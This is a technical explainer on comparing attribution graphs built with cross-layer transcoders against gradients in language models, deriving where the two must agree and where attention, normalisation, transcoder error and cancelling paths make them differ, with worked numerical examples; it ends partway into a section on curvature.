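# Checking attribution graphs against gradients in language model interpretability

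## What attribution graphs and gradients measure

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. One of its main tools for language models is the attribution graph, a diagram that estimates how much each of the model's internal features contributed to the output on a single prompt. A gradient is an older and more general quantity, the rate at which an output changes when something inside the network changes slightly. Researchers can compute both for the same features on the same prompt, so they may want to check the graph against the gradient. This comparison needs some care because the graph gives contributions in a simplified substitute for the model, while a gradient is a rate of change that researchers can compute in the model itself.

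### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, each token position carries a vector called the residual stream through the whole network. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output to it, so the vector at any depth equals the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

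Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several heads. At each position, a head uses a softmax, which is nonlinear, to compute weights over that position and the earlier ones. These weights are called the head's attention pattern. The head then linearly transforms the vectors from those positions and adds their weighted sum to the residual stream. If the weights are held fixed, the rest of the head's computation is linear.

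Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers act on each position separately. They multiply each position's vector by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiply by a second matrix. The entries between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons.

Normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before it enters a layer. The divisor depends on the vector, so this step is nonlinear too. At the end of the network, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

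### Features and transcoders

Single neurons are poor units of explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. A common account is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are learned directions in the model's activations. Each feature has its own activation, a number that measures how strongly its direction is present.

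A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to find such directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector from the few nonzero ones. An SAE describes what is present at one place in the model, but not how an MLP layer produced it. Following an SAE feature through an MLP still means going through a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

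A transcoder avoids this by learning the layer's computation. It takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the output. In the form used by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the equations are

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $x$ is the MLP input, $a$ the list of feature activations, $\hat{y}$ the predicted MLP output, and the $b$ terms are constant offsets. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature has two vectors of its own: an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines how active the feature is, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which the transcoder adds to the output in proportion to that activation. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}$ and the true output $y$, plus a penalty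 on the size of the activations that keeps most of them at zero. No term in this loss compares the derivatives of the transcoder with those of the MLP.

Transcoder features are about as interpretable as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from the same layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable.

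### From transcoder to graph

The current method of building attribution graphs comes from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), which extended the transcoder circuits of Dunefsky and colleagues. The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each take input at one layer and contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The resulting graphs are more compact than those built with ordinary per-layer transcoders, where near-duplicate features appear in many layers. However, a cross-layer transcoder needs a decoder matrix for every pair of layers, and Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, takes about 3,844 hours on an H100 processor. They trained dictionaries of up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

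Putting the transcoder in place of every MLP gives a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement produced the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts, though the test excluded easy prompts, where the original was more than 80% confident. Errors at one layer also distort the inputs to the next, and they accumulate.

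Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a second, better-fitting version for each prompt they studied, called the local replacement model. They ran the original model on the prompt and recorded its attention patterns and normalisation denominators, which the local replacement model treats as constants. At every layer and token position, they also added a constant equal to the part of the MLP output that the transcoder did not reproduce. With these corrections, all activations and logits match those of the original model exactly.

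The match is little evidence of the transcoder's quality. It is exact because the error terms absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026), which would also be true of a bad transcoder. The size of the error terms is a better guide. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports that its transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B explain roughly 70 to 80% of the variance they were trained to reproduce, leaving 20 to 30% for the error terms.

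The attribution graph represents this local replacement model. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features (each at a given token position), the error terms and the most probable output logits. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph shows how they affect later features but not what produced them.

### Edges

An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ measures the direct effect of one on the other, leaving out any effect that passes through a third feature. Ameisen and colleagues define it, in slightly different symbols, as

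$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^{\top}\, J^{\blacktriangledown}_{(c_s,\ell)\to(c_t,\ell_t)}\, d_s^{\,\ell}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature on this prompt, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the virtual weight, the strength of the connection per unit of activation. The source is at layer $\ell_s$ and token position $c_s$, and the target is at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$. The vector $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and the sum runs over the layers between source and target to which the source contributes. The vector $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ maps a small change in the residual stream at the source's position and layer $\ell$ to the resulting change at the target. The triangle marks the stop-gradients, which treat attention patterns, normalisation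 denominators and MLP outputs as constants. This matrix is therefore a sum over all routes through residual connections and attention heads with fixed weights. If source and target share a position and no attention head lies on the route between them, the virtual weight reduces to the dot product of the decoder and encoder vectors, up to the fixed rescaling from normalisation. Dunefsky and colleagues had used that dot product because it does not depend on the prompt.

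*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how to compute the edges without writing out the matrix. For a target feature, the software places the encoder vector at the input of the target's MLP layer as if it were a gradient, and backpropagates from there with the nonlinear parts detached. It then takes the dot product of the gradient at each earlier node's output with that node's output vector, which for a feature is its decoder vector times its activation. One backward pass gives all the edges into one target, and repeating it for every target fills in the graph. The paper limited this to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes. For a logit, the starting vector is the token's unembedding vector minus the average over the vocabulary, so these edges account for how far the logit is above the average logit.

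Because all the remaining steps between features are linear, the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, the number $h_t$ that enters its activation function:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s\to t},$$

plus a constant if the transcoder has offset terms. Take a target with three incoming edges. Source feature 1 has activation 6 and virtual weight 2, source feature 2 has activation 1 and virtual weight −5, and an error node contributes 3. The edges are 12, −5 and 3, and the pre-activation is 10.

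The sum gives the pre-activation, not the activation, because the activation function is the only nonlinearity left in the local replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, which returns a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and returns zero otherwise. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image-generating diffusion models, gives two reasons for decomposing the pre-activation: the decomposition is exact, and it is informative even for inactive features. A related sum holds over longer distances. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that in a graph of this type, the attributions of all nodes without inputs add up to the target's activation.

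Edges leave out whatever a feature does by changing attention patterns. In one example from *Circuit Tracing*, the model is given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and continues with "DAG". The graph traces that output to the words Digital, Analytics and Group, while National has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that National matters mainly by changing attention patterns, which their method does not explain.

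### Pruning and graph influence

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is to discard most of the graph. This requires a score for every node that takes account of indirect effects as well as direct ones. Ameisen and colleagues compute it in three moves. They replace every edge by its absolute value. They divide the edges into each target by their total, so that the inputs of every node sum to one. Then they add up the contributions of all paths from a node to the output, where the contribution of a path is the product of the normalised edges along it. If $M$ is the matrix of normalised edges, with $M_{ts}$ the share of target $t$'s input that comes from source $s$, the sum over paths of every length is

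$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I-M)^{-1} - I,$$

with $I$ the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms, because no path in the graph leads back to its start. The graph influence of node $s$ is $\sum_t p_t B_{ts}$, where $p_t$ is the model's probability for the token if $t$ is a logit node and zero otherwise.

In the example, the three edges 12, −5 and 3 become shares of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. Suppose the target feature supplies half of the normalised input to a single logit with probability one. Suppose also that source feature 1 has a direct edge to that logit with a share of 0.1. The influence of source feature 1 is then 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4.

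Pruning keeps the highest-ranked nodes that together account for 80% of the influence, and then the edges that account for 98% of the influence that remains. These are also the default settings in the open-source package *circuit-tracer*, by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025). Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary. On their prompts, pruning cut the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold.

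Graph influence ranks nodes but has no sign. Source feature 2 pushes the target down, but its share would also be 0.25 if it pushed the target up by the same amount. If a feature raises a logit along one path and lowers it equally along another, it has no net effect, but both paths still add to its influence. The normalisation also removes the scale, so an influence of 0.4 does not correspond to any number of logits.

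### Gradients, Jacobians and attributions

The Jacobian of a function with several inputs and outputs is the matrix of its derivatives. Its entry in row $p$ and column $q$ is $\partial f_p / \partial x_q$, the rate at which output $p$ changes with input $q$. The $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ in the edge formula is a Jacobian with some parts of the network held constant. For a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, a Jacobian from one position and layer to another has about four million entries, so researchers mostly compute products with it. A vector-Jacobian product, $u^{\top}J$, gives the sensitivity of one chosen combination of outputs to every input, and takes one backward pass. A Jacobian-vector product, $Jv$, gives the response of every output when the input moves in one chosen direction. The virtual weight of an edge multiplies the Jacobian by the target's encoder vector on the left and the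 source's decoder vector on the right.

One can take a derivative with respect to a transcoder feature even though the feature is not a variable in the original model. To change a feature in the original model, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* adds the feature's decoder vector, scaled by the size of the change, to the output of the MLP layer. The derivative with respect to this change, called the feature's sensitivity, is the dot product of the decoder vector with the gradient at the MLP output. Holding attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs constant gives a frozen gradient, while holding nothing constant gives the full gradient, which is the ordinary derivative of the original model.

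An attribution is a different quantity. It estimates how much of the output is due to a feature at its present activation, and the simplest way to get one from a gradient is to multiply the two:

$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}.$$

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, motivate gradient times input by analogy with linear models, where practitioners routinely inspect the product of each coefficient and its input value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that gradient times input equals this product on a linear model, as do several other attribution methods.

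The earlier example is such a linear model. The sensitivities of its target are the virtual weights, 2 for source feature 1 and −5 for source feature 2. Multiplying them by the features' activations, 6 and 1, gives attributions of 12 and −5, which reverses their order by magnitude. Feature 1 therefore did more to produce the target's present value, but a small change to feature 2 would have a larger effect than the same change to feature 1. The signs of the sensitivities and attributions agree because ReLU and JumpReLU activations are never negative. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) uses "sensitivity" for the gradient and "saliency" for gradient times input, and notes that a model can be sensitive to an input that was not important for the prediction.

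Outside linear models gradient times input can fail badly, since it depends on the slope at a single point. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives $x$ no credit at all, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 is what raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

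$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

For the function above with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over half of the line and 0 over the other half, so the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output. In general, the integrated gradients of all inputs add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, which the paper calls completeness. The method needs 20 to 300 evaluations, while gradient times input needs one, and its result depends on the baseline. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based methods, describes integrated gradients as a smoother version of gradient times input. The two methods give identical results on a linear model with a baseline of zero.

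### Why compare them

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their replacement model "may use different mechanisms from the underlying model". This is possible even when the two models agree exactly on one prompt. Suppose an MLP computes $y = 3x$ and the transcoder has learned $\hat{y} = 2x$. At $x = 1$, the error term adds the missing 1, so the two values match. The error term stays fixed when $x$ changes, so at $x = 2$ the MLP gives 6 but the replacement gives 5, because its slope is still 2 instead of 3. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point but becomes less accurate farther away. This comparison slightly overstates the replacement model's accuracy, because a first-order Taylor approximation also has the correct slope at that point.

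*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes two standards, reconstruction and replacement. Reconstruction is how well the transcoder reproduces the MLP's output. Replacement is how well the substitute model as a whole stands in for the original. According to the paper, replacement matters because a change made to the substitute should have the same effect as the same change made to the original. A derivative measures the effect of a very small change, and researchers can take it in the original model, where the MLPs are still in place and the transcoder supplies only the direction of the change.

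The direct way to test an attribution graph is to change a feature by a finite amount and rerun the original model, as Ameisen and colleagues did to validate their graphs. Each change requires a new run, whereas one backward pass gives the derivative of a logit with respect to every feature on the prompt. But the full gradient also includes the effects of shifts in attention patterns and normalisation, which the graph leaves out by design. The gradient and the graph therefore agree only under particular conditions, and they can differ even when the transcoder is perfect.

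## Where the mathematics requires agreement and where it does not

### An edge is a gradient times an activation

A graph and a gradient can agree for a trivial reason, because part of the graph is a gradient. Ameisen and colleagues note that the virtual weight $w_{s\to t}$ is the derivative of the target's pre-activation with respect to the source's activation, with stop-gradients on the nonlinearities. An edge is therefore

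$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \left.\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial a_s}\right|_{\text{frozen}}.$$

Computing this frozen gradient separately and multiplying it by $a_s$ must give the same value as the edge, up to rounding error, whether the transcoder is good or bad. A mismatch means there is a bug, such as a decoder vector from the wrong layer or an attention pattern that the software failed to detach. The check is therefore useful for testing new code, but passing it provides no evidence about the language model.

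The same is true of effects that pass through other features. In the replacement model, an active feature has a slope of one (a change in its pre-activation carries over in full to its activation) and an inactive feature has a slope of zero. The derivative of a logit $y$ with respect to a source feature is then a sum over all paths through active features, with each path contributing the product of its virtual weights:

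$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_s} = w_{s\to y} + \sum_{m} w_{s\to m}\,w_{m\to y} + \sum_{m,n} w_{s\to m}\,w_{m\to n}\,w_{n\to y} + \dots$$

Multiplying by $a_s$ gives the feature's total attribution. For example, if an edge contributes 12 to a feature's pre-activation and that feature has a virtual weight of 0.5 to the logit, the path through both contributes 12 × 0.5 = 6 to the logit. One backward pass through the replacement model gives the same totals as summing the paths in the unpruned graph, so comparing them can also reveal only errors in the code.

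Sign agreement between attributions and sensitivities is also guaranteed, because active features have positive activations. Finding 100% sign agreement between a graph's attributions and the frozen gradients of the same replacement model is therefore uninformative.

Rankings are different. The size of an attribution satisfies

$$\log |A_s| = \log a_s + \log |w_s|,$$

where $w_s$ is the sensitivity, so the ranking by attribution depends on the activations as much as on the sensitivities. Suppose the two logarithms are independent across features and vary equally. The correlation between $\log|A_s|$ and $\log|w_s|$ is then $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, with no error in either quantity. It is lower still if activations vary more than sensitivities. A modest rank correlation between a graph and a raw gradient is therefore to be expected, and the obvious remedy is to multiply the gradient by the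 activation before ranking.

All this assumes that the gradient and the graph hold the same things constant, and published graphs differ in what they hold constant. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) follows the usual definition of an edge. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), attribution passes through the base model's MLPs, so an edge includes indirect effects that the usual definition would exclude. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) connects SAE features in neighbouring layers through the ordinary Jacobian of the block between them. Its graph therefore matches the full gradient of that block by definition, while a graph with the usual edges generally does not.

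### Four comparisons

To learn something about the model, a researcher has to compare the graph with a derivative that is not mathematically guaranteed to match it. Four comparisons are natural, and each lets something vary that the previous one held fixed.

| Compared with the graph's total attribution | What can respond to the change | New source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen gradient in the replacement model | Active transcoder features | Bugs only |
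| Frozen gradient in the original model | The original MLPs | Different slopes in transcoder and MLP |
| Full gradient in the original model | MLPs, attention patterns and normalisation | Effects that the graph leaves out by design |
| Finite intervention in the original model | The same parts, over a finite distance | Curvature, and features that switch on or off |

In the strict sense, a frozen gradient in the original model holds MLP outputs constant, as well as attention patterns and normalisation denominators. This leaves only the direct routes through residual connections and attention heads, which do not involve the transcoder. The matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ in the edge formula is already a Jacobian of the original model along these routes, so the strict version reproduces the direct edge and is another test of the code. Testing the transcoder requires letting the original MLPs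 respond while keeping attention patterns and normalisation denominators fixed. The table uses this looser version, as does the rest of this section when it refers to the original model.

The order matters because the difference between neighbouring rows has a known cause. If the graph agrees with the frozen gradient in the original model but not with the full gradient, the transcoders have the right slopes in the relevant directions and the gap comes from attention or normalisation. Comparing the graph with only the full gradient gives a single discrepancy, which could come from the transcoders, attention or normalisation.

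A finite intervention is the strongest comparison only if the experimenter lets the model respond. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed in their interventions, so their results omit any effect that works by changing where the model attends. They note that this makes direct effects between features "nearly forced to be confirmed", because the source's decoder vector reaches the target's encoder vector through fixed linear maps. If the intervention extends up to the target's own layer, confirmation is guaranteed, which is the edge identity applied to a finite change instead of a small one. Their interventions do test indirect effects, where feature A excites feature B and B must then excite feature C in the original model too.

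### Changing a feature in the original model

In the original model, a feature's sensitivity is the derivative along its decoder vector. With $m$ for the MLP output at the feature's layer and token position, and $d_i$ for the decoder vector, this is

$$D_i\,y = \left.\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,y(m+\varepsilon d_i)\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = d_i^{\top}\nabla_m\,y .$$

Multiplying the feature's activation by a factor $\alpha$ adds $(\alpha-1)\,a_i d_i$ to the MLP output. The derivative therefore predicts a change in $y$ of $(\alpha-1)\,a_i\,D_i y$. Setting $\alpha=0$ removes the feature, and the predicted change is then $-a_i D_i y$, the negative of its attribution. This is a case of attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching* as a fast linear approximation to interventions on activations.

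For a per-layer transcoder, this definition is all that is needed. A cross-layer feature has a separate decoder vector $d_i^{\,\ell}$ for every layer it writes to, and the obvious extension is to add up the derivatives:

$$\sum_{\ell} \big(d_i^{\,\ell}\big)^{\top}\nabla_{m^{\ell}}\,y .$$

This sum can count the same effect twice. Suppose that, in the original model, the MLP in layer 1 outputs $m^1 = x$, the MLP in layer 2 takes $m^1$ as input and outputs $m^2 = 2m^1$, and the logit is $m^1 + m^2 = 3x$. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce both layers with one feature of activation $x$, whose decoder values are 1 for layer 1 and 2 for layer 2. The graph correctly gives this feature a sensitivity of 3. But in the original model, adding $\varepsilon$ to the output of layer 1 already increases the output of layer 2 by $2\varepsilon$. Adding the feature's own $2\varepsilon$ to layer 2 brings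 the total change in the logit to $5\varepsilon$, so the summed derivative is 5.

Changing only layer 1 would fix this example, but it would fail if the layer-2 MLP computed $2x$ directly from the original input. The same transcoder fits this second model perfectly, with the same activations and decoder values, but now the summed derivative of 3 is correct and changing only layer 1 gives 1. The right procedure depends on whether the later MLP computes its output from the earlier one's, which cannot be determined from the transcoder. Chains of this kind may be common among cross-layer features, since *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that these transcoders can rewrite a computation of several steps as a sum of single steps.

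Ameisen and colleagues avoid double counting by computing the changed MLP outputs for a chosen range of layers, fixing the outputs at those values, and letting only later layers respond. The equivalent for a derivative is to stop gradients at the MLP outputs inside the range. The choice of range affects the result. A short range leaves out some of the feature's decoder vectors, while a long one overwrites indirect effects between layers in the range. If the range covers every layer, none of the original MLPs can respond, and the comparison again holds by construction. The remaining derivations assume per-layer transcoders, which avoid this problem.

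### Three sources of the gap

Let $g_{\text{full}}$ be the full gradient of the target along a feature's decoder vector. Let $g_{A}$ be the same derivative with attention patterns frozen, $g_{AN}$ the derivative with normalisation denominators frozen as well, and $g_{R}$ the derivative in the local replacement model. Then

$$g_{\text{full}} - g_{R} = \underbrace{(g_{\text{full}} - g_{A})}_{\text{attention patterns}} + \underbrace{(g_{A} - g_{AN})}_{\text{normalisation}} + \underbrace{(g_{AN} - g_{R})}_{\text{transcoder slopes}} .$$

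Multiplying by the feature's activation turns each term into a difference between attributions. The sum is exact, but the size of each term depends on what the researcher freezes first. A path through several layers can include a shift in attention at one layer and a shift in normalisation at another, and the split assigns their joint effect to whichever is frozen first. Anyone who reports the terms should therefore state the order of freezing.

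The transcoder term comes from the error nodes. Write the MLP as $f(x) = t(x) + e(x)$, where $t$ is the transcoder and $e$ is its reconstruction error. Differentiating gives

$$J_f = J_t + J_e .$$

The local replacement model holds the reconstruction error constant, so it sets the error's derivative, $J_e$, to zero. This is the only term missing from the replacement model's derivative at each MLP.

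A small error can have a large derivative. An error of $0.01\sin(1000x)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. Trained networks are unlikely to behave this badly, but the size of the mismatch in practice has to be measured. Of the three terms, only this mismatch is evidence of a flaw in the transcoder, because the attention and normalisation terms would be there even if the transcoder were perfect.

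### The attention-pattern term

At one token position, let an attention head's score for position $i$ be $s_i$, its softmax weight $p_i$, and the vector it takes from that position, the value vector, $v_i$. The head's output is

$$o = \sum_i p_i v_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}} .$$

A small change earlier in the network can alter both the values and the scores. By the product rule,

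$$do = \sum_i p_i\,dv_i + \sum_i v_i\,dp_i .$$

Differentiating the softmax gives $dp_i = p_i\big(ds_i - \sum_k p_k\,ds_k\big)$. Substituting this and collecting terms yields

$$do = \underbrace{\sum_i p_i\,dv_i}_{\text{frozen}} + \underbrace{\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - o)\,ds_i}_{\text{attention patterns}} .$$

An attribution graph contains only the frozen part. The other part is the covariance, under the attention weights, between the values and the changes in score. It is positive when the scores rise at positions whose values are above the head's average output. It is zero if all positions have the same value, if every score changes by the same amount, or if the head puts all its weight on one position.

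*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) derives the same decomposition for the gradients of a transformer's inputs. It separates the effect on a token's key (the vector that other positions match against) from the effect on its query (the vector it uses to match them). A feature can change the attention scores through either the key or the query.

The attention term can outweigh the frozen one. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions whose values, measured along the direction that matters for the target, are 2 and 0. The output is 1. If one unit of a feature raises the value at the first position by 0.1 and lowers the attention score there by 0.2, the frozen derivative is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The attention term is 0.5 × (2 − 1) × (−0.2) = −0.1, so the full derivative is −0.05. The feature's effect is therefore 0.05 in the graph and −0.05 in the gradient,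 and both are correct because only the gradient includes the change in attention.

Few measurements show how large the attention term is in real models. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), freezing the attention weights preserved 0.90 of the effect of replacing an entire internal state with the state from another prompt. This suggests that the term is small, but the experiment measured one large change rather than the thousands of small features in a graph. In the same experiments, a more selective intervention along a learned direction had side effects that worked largely through the attention weights. The term may therefore be large for individual features even when it is small for whole states, and on some prompts most of the computation is determining where to attend.

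### The normalisation term

Many language models use root-mean-square normalisation, which divides a vector $x$ of $d$ entries by the root of their mean square:

$$n(x) = \frac{x}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2} .$$

(Real implementations also multiply by a learned gain and add a tiny constant under the root, which make no difference to the argument.) If $r$ is frozen, the Jacobian is simply $I/r$. If it can vary, then $dr = x^{\top}dx/(d\,r)$, and the quotient rule gives

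$$J = \frac{1}{r}\left(I - \frac{x\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}\right).$$

The matrix $x x^{\top}/\|x\|^2$ projects onto the direction of $x$, so the full derivative is the frozen derivative with all movement along $x$ removed. This must be true because lengthening $x$ without turning it leaves $n(x)$ unchanged. Layer normalisation, an older variant, also subtracts the mean of the entries. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) gives its gradient, which has the same projection and a second one for the mean. Subtracting the mean is linear, so it appears in both the frozen and the full derivative and does not add to the difference between them.

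If a residual stream consists of two features with activations 3 and 4, each writing to its own coordinate, then $x = (3, 4)$. The readout vector is $(1, 1)$, so the logit is the sum of the two normalised entries. The root mean square of $x$ is $r = \sqrt{12.5} = 3.536$, the normalised vector is $(0.849, 1.131)$, and the logit is 1.980.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 4 | |
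| Frozen sensitivity | 0.283 | 0.283 | |
| Frozen attribution | 0.849 | 1.131 | 1.980 |
| Full sensitivity | 0.045 | −0.034 | |
| Full gradient × activation | 0.136 | −0.136 | 0 |

The frozen attributions add up to the logit, while the full ones add up to zero because their sum is the effect of scaling up $x$ without changing its direction, which leaves the output unchanged. Feature 2 has the larger frozen attribution, yet its full sensitivity is negative. This example involves no transcoder error, attention or approximation. A test that counted each change of sign as a failure would give the graph a score of 50%.

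Removing each feature in turn gives a third answer. With feature 2 set to zero, $x = (3, 0)$ and the logit falls from 1.980 to 1.414. Setting only feature 1 to zero also gives 1.414, so either removal lowers the logit by 0.566. The frozen attributions predict losses of 0.849 for feature 1 and 1.131 for feature 2. The full gradient predicts a loss of 0.136 for feature 1 and a gain of 0.136 for feature 2. The graph therefore gives the right sign for feature 2, unlike the full gradient. The gradient's sign is wrong because the logit is highest when the two entries are equal, so it falls both when feature 2 rises slightly above 4 and when feature 2 is removed.

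The same calculation works for any contribution to the residual stream. If a feature contributes the vector $c_i = a_i d_i$, and $z$ is the target as read from the normalised residual stream, then

$$\text{full attribution}_i = \text{frozen attribution}_i - z\,\frac{x^{\top}c_i}{\|x\|^2} .$$

Compared with freezing the final normalisation, taking the full gradient lowers each feature's attribution by the target value times the feature's share of the squared length of the residual stream. The shares of all contributions add up to one, so the reductions add up to the whole target value. Suppose the target is a logit of 15 and a feature's share is 2%. Its attribution drops by 0.3, which barely matters if the frozen attribution was 3 but turns 0.2 into −0.1. If the target were a logit difference of 1, the same feature would lose only 0.02. Sign changes from the final normalisation should therefore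 be most frequent among weak features and among those that point along the residual stream. Normalisation in earlier layers has similar effects on the inputs of those layers.

Ali and colleagues observed this collapse in two trained transformers, one that classifies the sentiment of film reviews and one that classifies images of digits. For each model, they summed gradient times input over all inputs and compared the total with the model's output. The totals did not track the outputs, and for the digit model they were almost anticorrelated with them. After the researchers detached attention weights and normalisation denominators, the totals tracked the outputs closely.

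They then tested which scores identify the inputs that matter. Starting from an empty text, they added words in order of their score and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, ordinary gradient times input scored 0.847. Detaching only the attention weights gave 0.855, detaching only the normalisation gave 0.907, and detaching both gave 0.908. The frozen derivative is the better measure of contribution on this test, and nearly all of the gain comes from normalisation. These scores are for input words in classifiers, so they give little direct evidence about transcoder features, but they weaken the assumption that the full gradient is right wherever it disagrees with a frozen one.

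The fact that the frozen derivative's attributions add up is not a good reason to prefer it. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) detached the nonlinear parts of several open models, including the gates inside their MLPs, and multiplied the resulting Jacobian by the input embeddings. The product matched the model's output embedding with a relative error of about one in a million, and the ordinary Jacobian did not match it as closely. The match holds only at the input where the Jacobian was computed, and it does not show that the slopes are right.

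Freezing part of a function can preserve its value at a point but give its slope the wrong sign. This happens with the Swish function, $x\cdot\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. At $x = -2$, freezing $\sigma(x)$ gives a slope of 0.119. Multiplying that slope by −2 gives the function's exact value, but the true slope is −0.091.

It is less clear how much normalisation matters for interventions. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but over more layers their magnitudes diverged widely. They suspect the cause is the replacement model's lack of normalisation denominators. But *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compared attribution patching with real interventions in GPT-2 Small, and found that the two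 agreed no better in a version without layer normalisation. These findings are compatible because attribution patching uses the full gradient, which already includes the effect of normalisation on small changes, whereas the replacement model leaves that effect out.

### Cancelling paths

Disagreement can also arise inside the replacement model, when a researcher compares a gradient with graph influence instead of attribution. Let a source feature with activation 1 be the only input to two intermediate features, with a virtual weight of 1 to each. One intermediate feature has a virtual weight of +1 to the logit and the other has −1. The derivative of the logit with respect to the source is

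$$1\times 1 + 1\times(-1) = 0 .$$

Graph influence uses unsigned shares instead. Each of the two intermediate features receives all its input from the source, and the logit receives half its input from each feature. If the logit's probability is one, the source's influence is 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1, the highest possible value.

Both numbers are correct. The net effect of changing the source is zero, and its graph influence is one because every path to the logit runs through it. Graph influence is the better guide to which nodes to keep in a diagram, because pruning the source would leave both intermediate features unexplained. But it is a poor guide to the effect of removing the source, which is zero in this example. A low correlation between graph influence and gradients may therefore only mean that many features have cancelling effects. The quantity to compare with a gradient is the signed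 total attribution, which is computed from the same graph.

Cancellation also makes gradients less reliable for predicting the effects of interventions, because a small error in either of two nearly cancelling effects can be large relative to their sum. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.00 on the output and an indirect effect of −0.90, so its true total effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. If it overestimates by 15%, the estimated total has the wrong sign.

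Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that effects along different routes do cancel in practice, causing attribution patching to overlook important components. To correct this, their GradDrop method runs the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking one of the cancelling routes exposes the other. To check that cancellation was the cause, they calculated the ratio of each component's direct effect to its total effect. A ratio well above one means that indirect effects cancel most of the direct effect. Of the three most significant omissions that GradDrop corrected, two involved components with ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, and the third involved a component with no direct effect. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so GradDrop, like graph influence, measures involvement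 and cannot settle a disagreement about direction.

### Curvature and saturation

Even the full gradient describes only very small changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, expand the effect of a finite change $\delta$ to second order:

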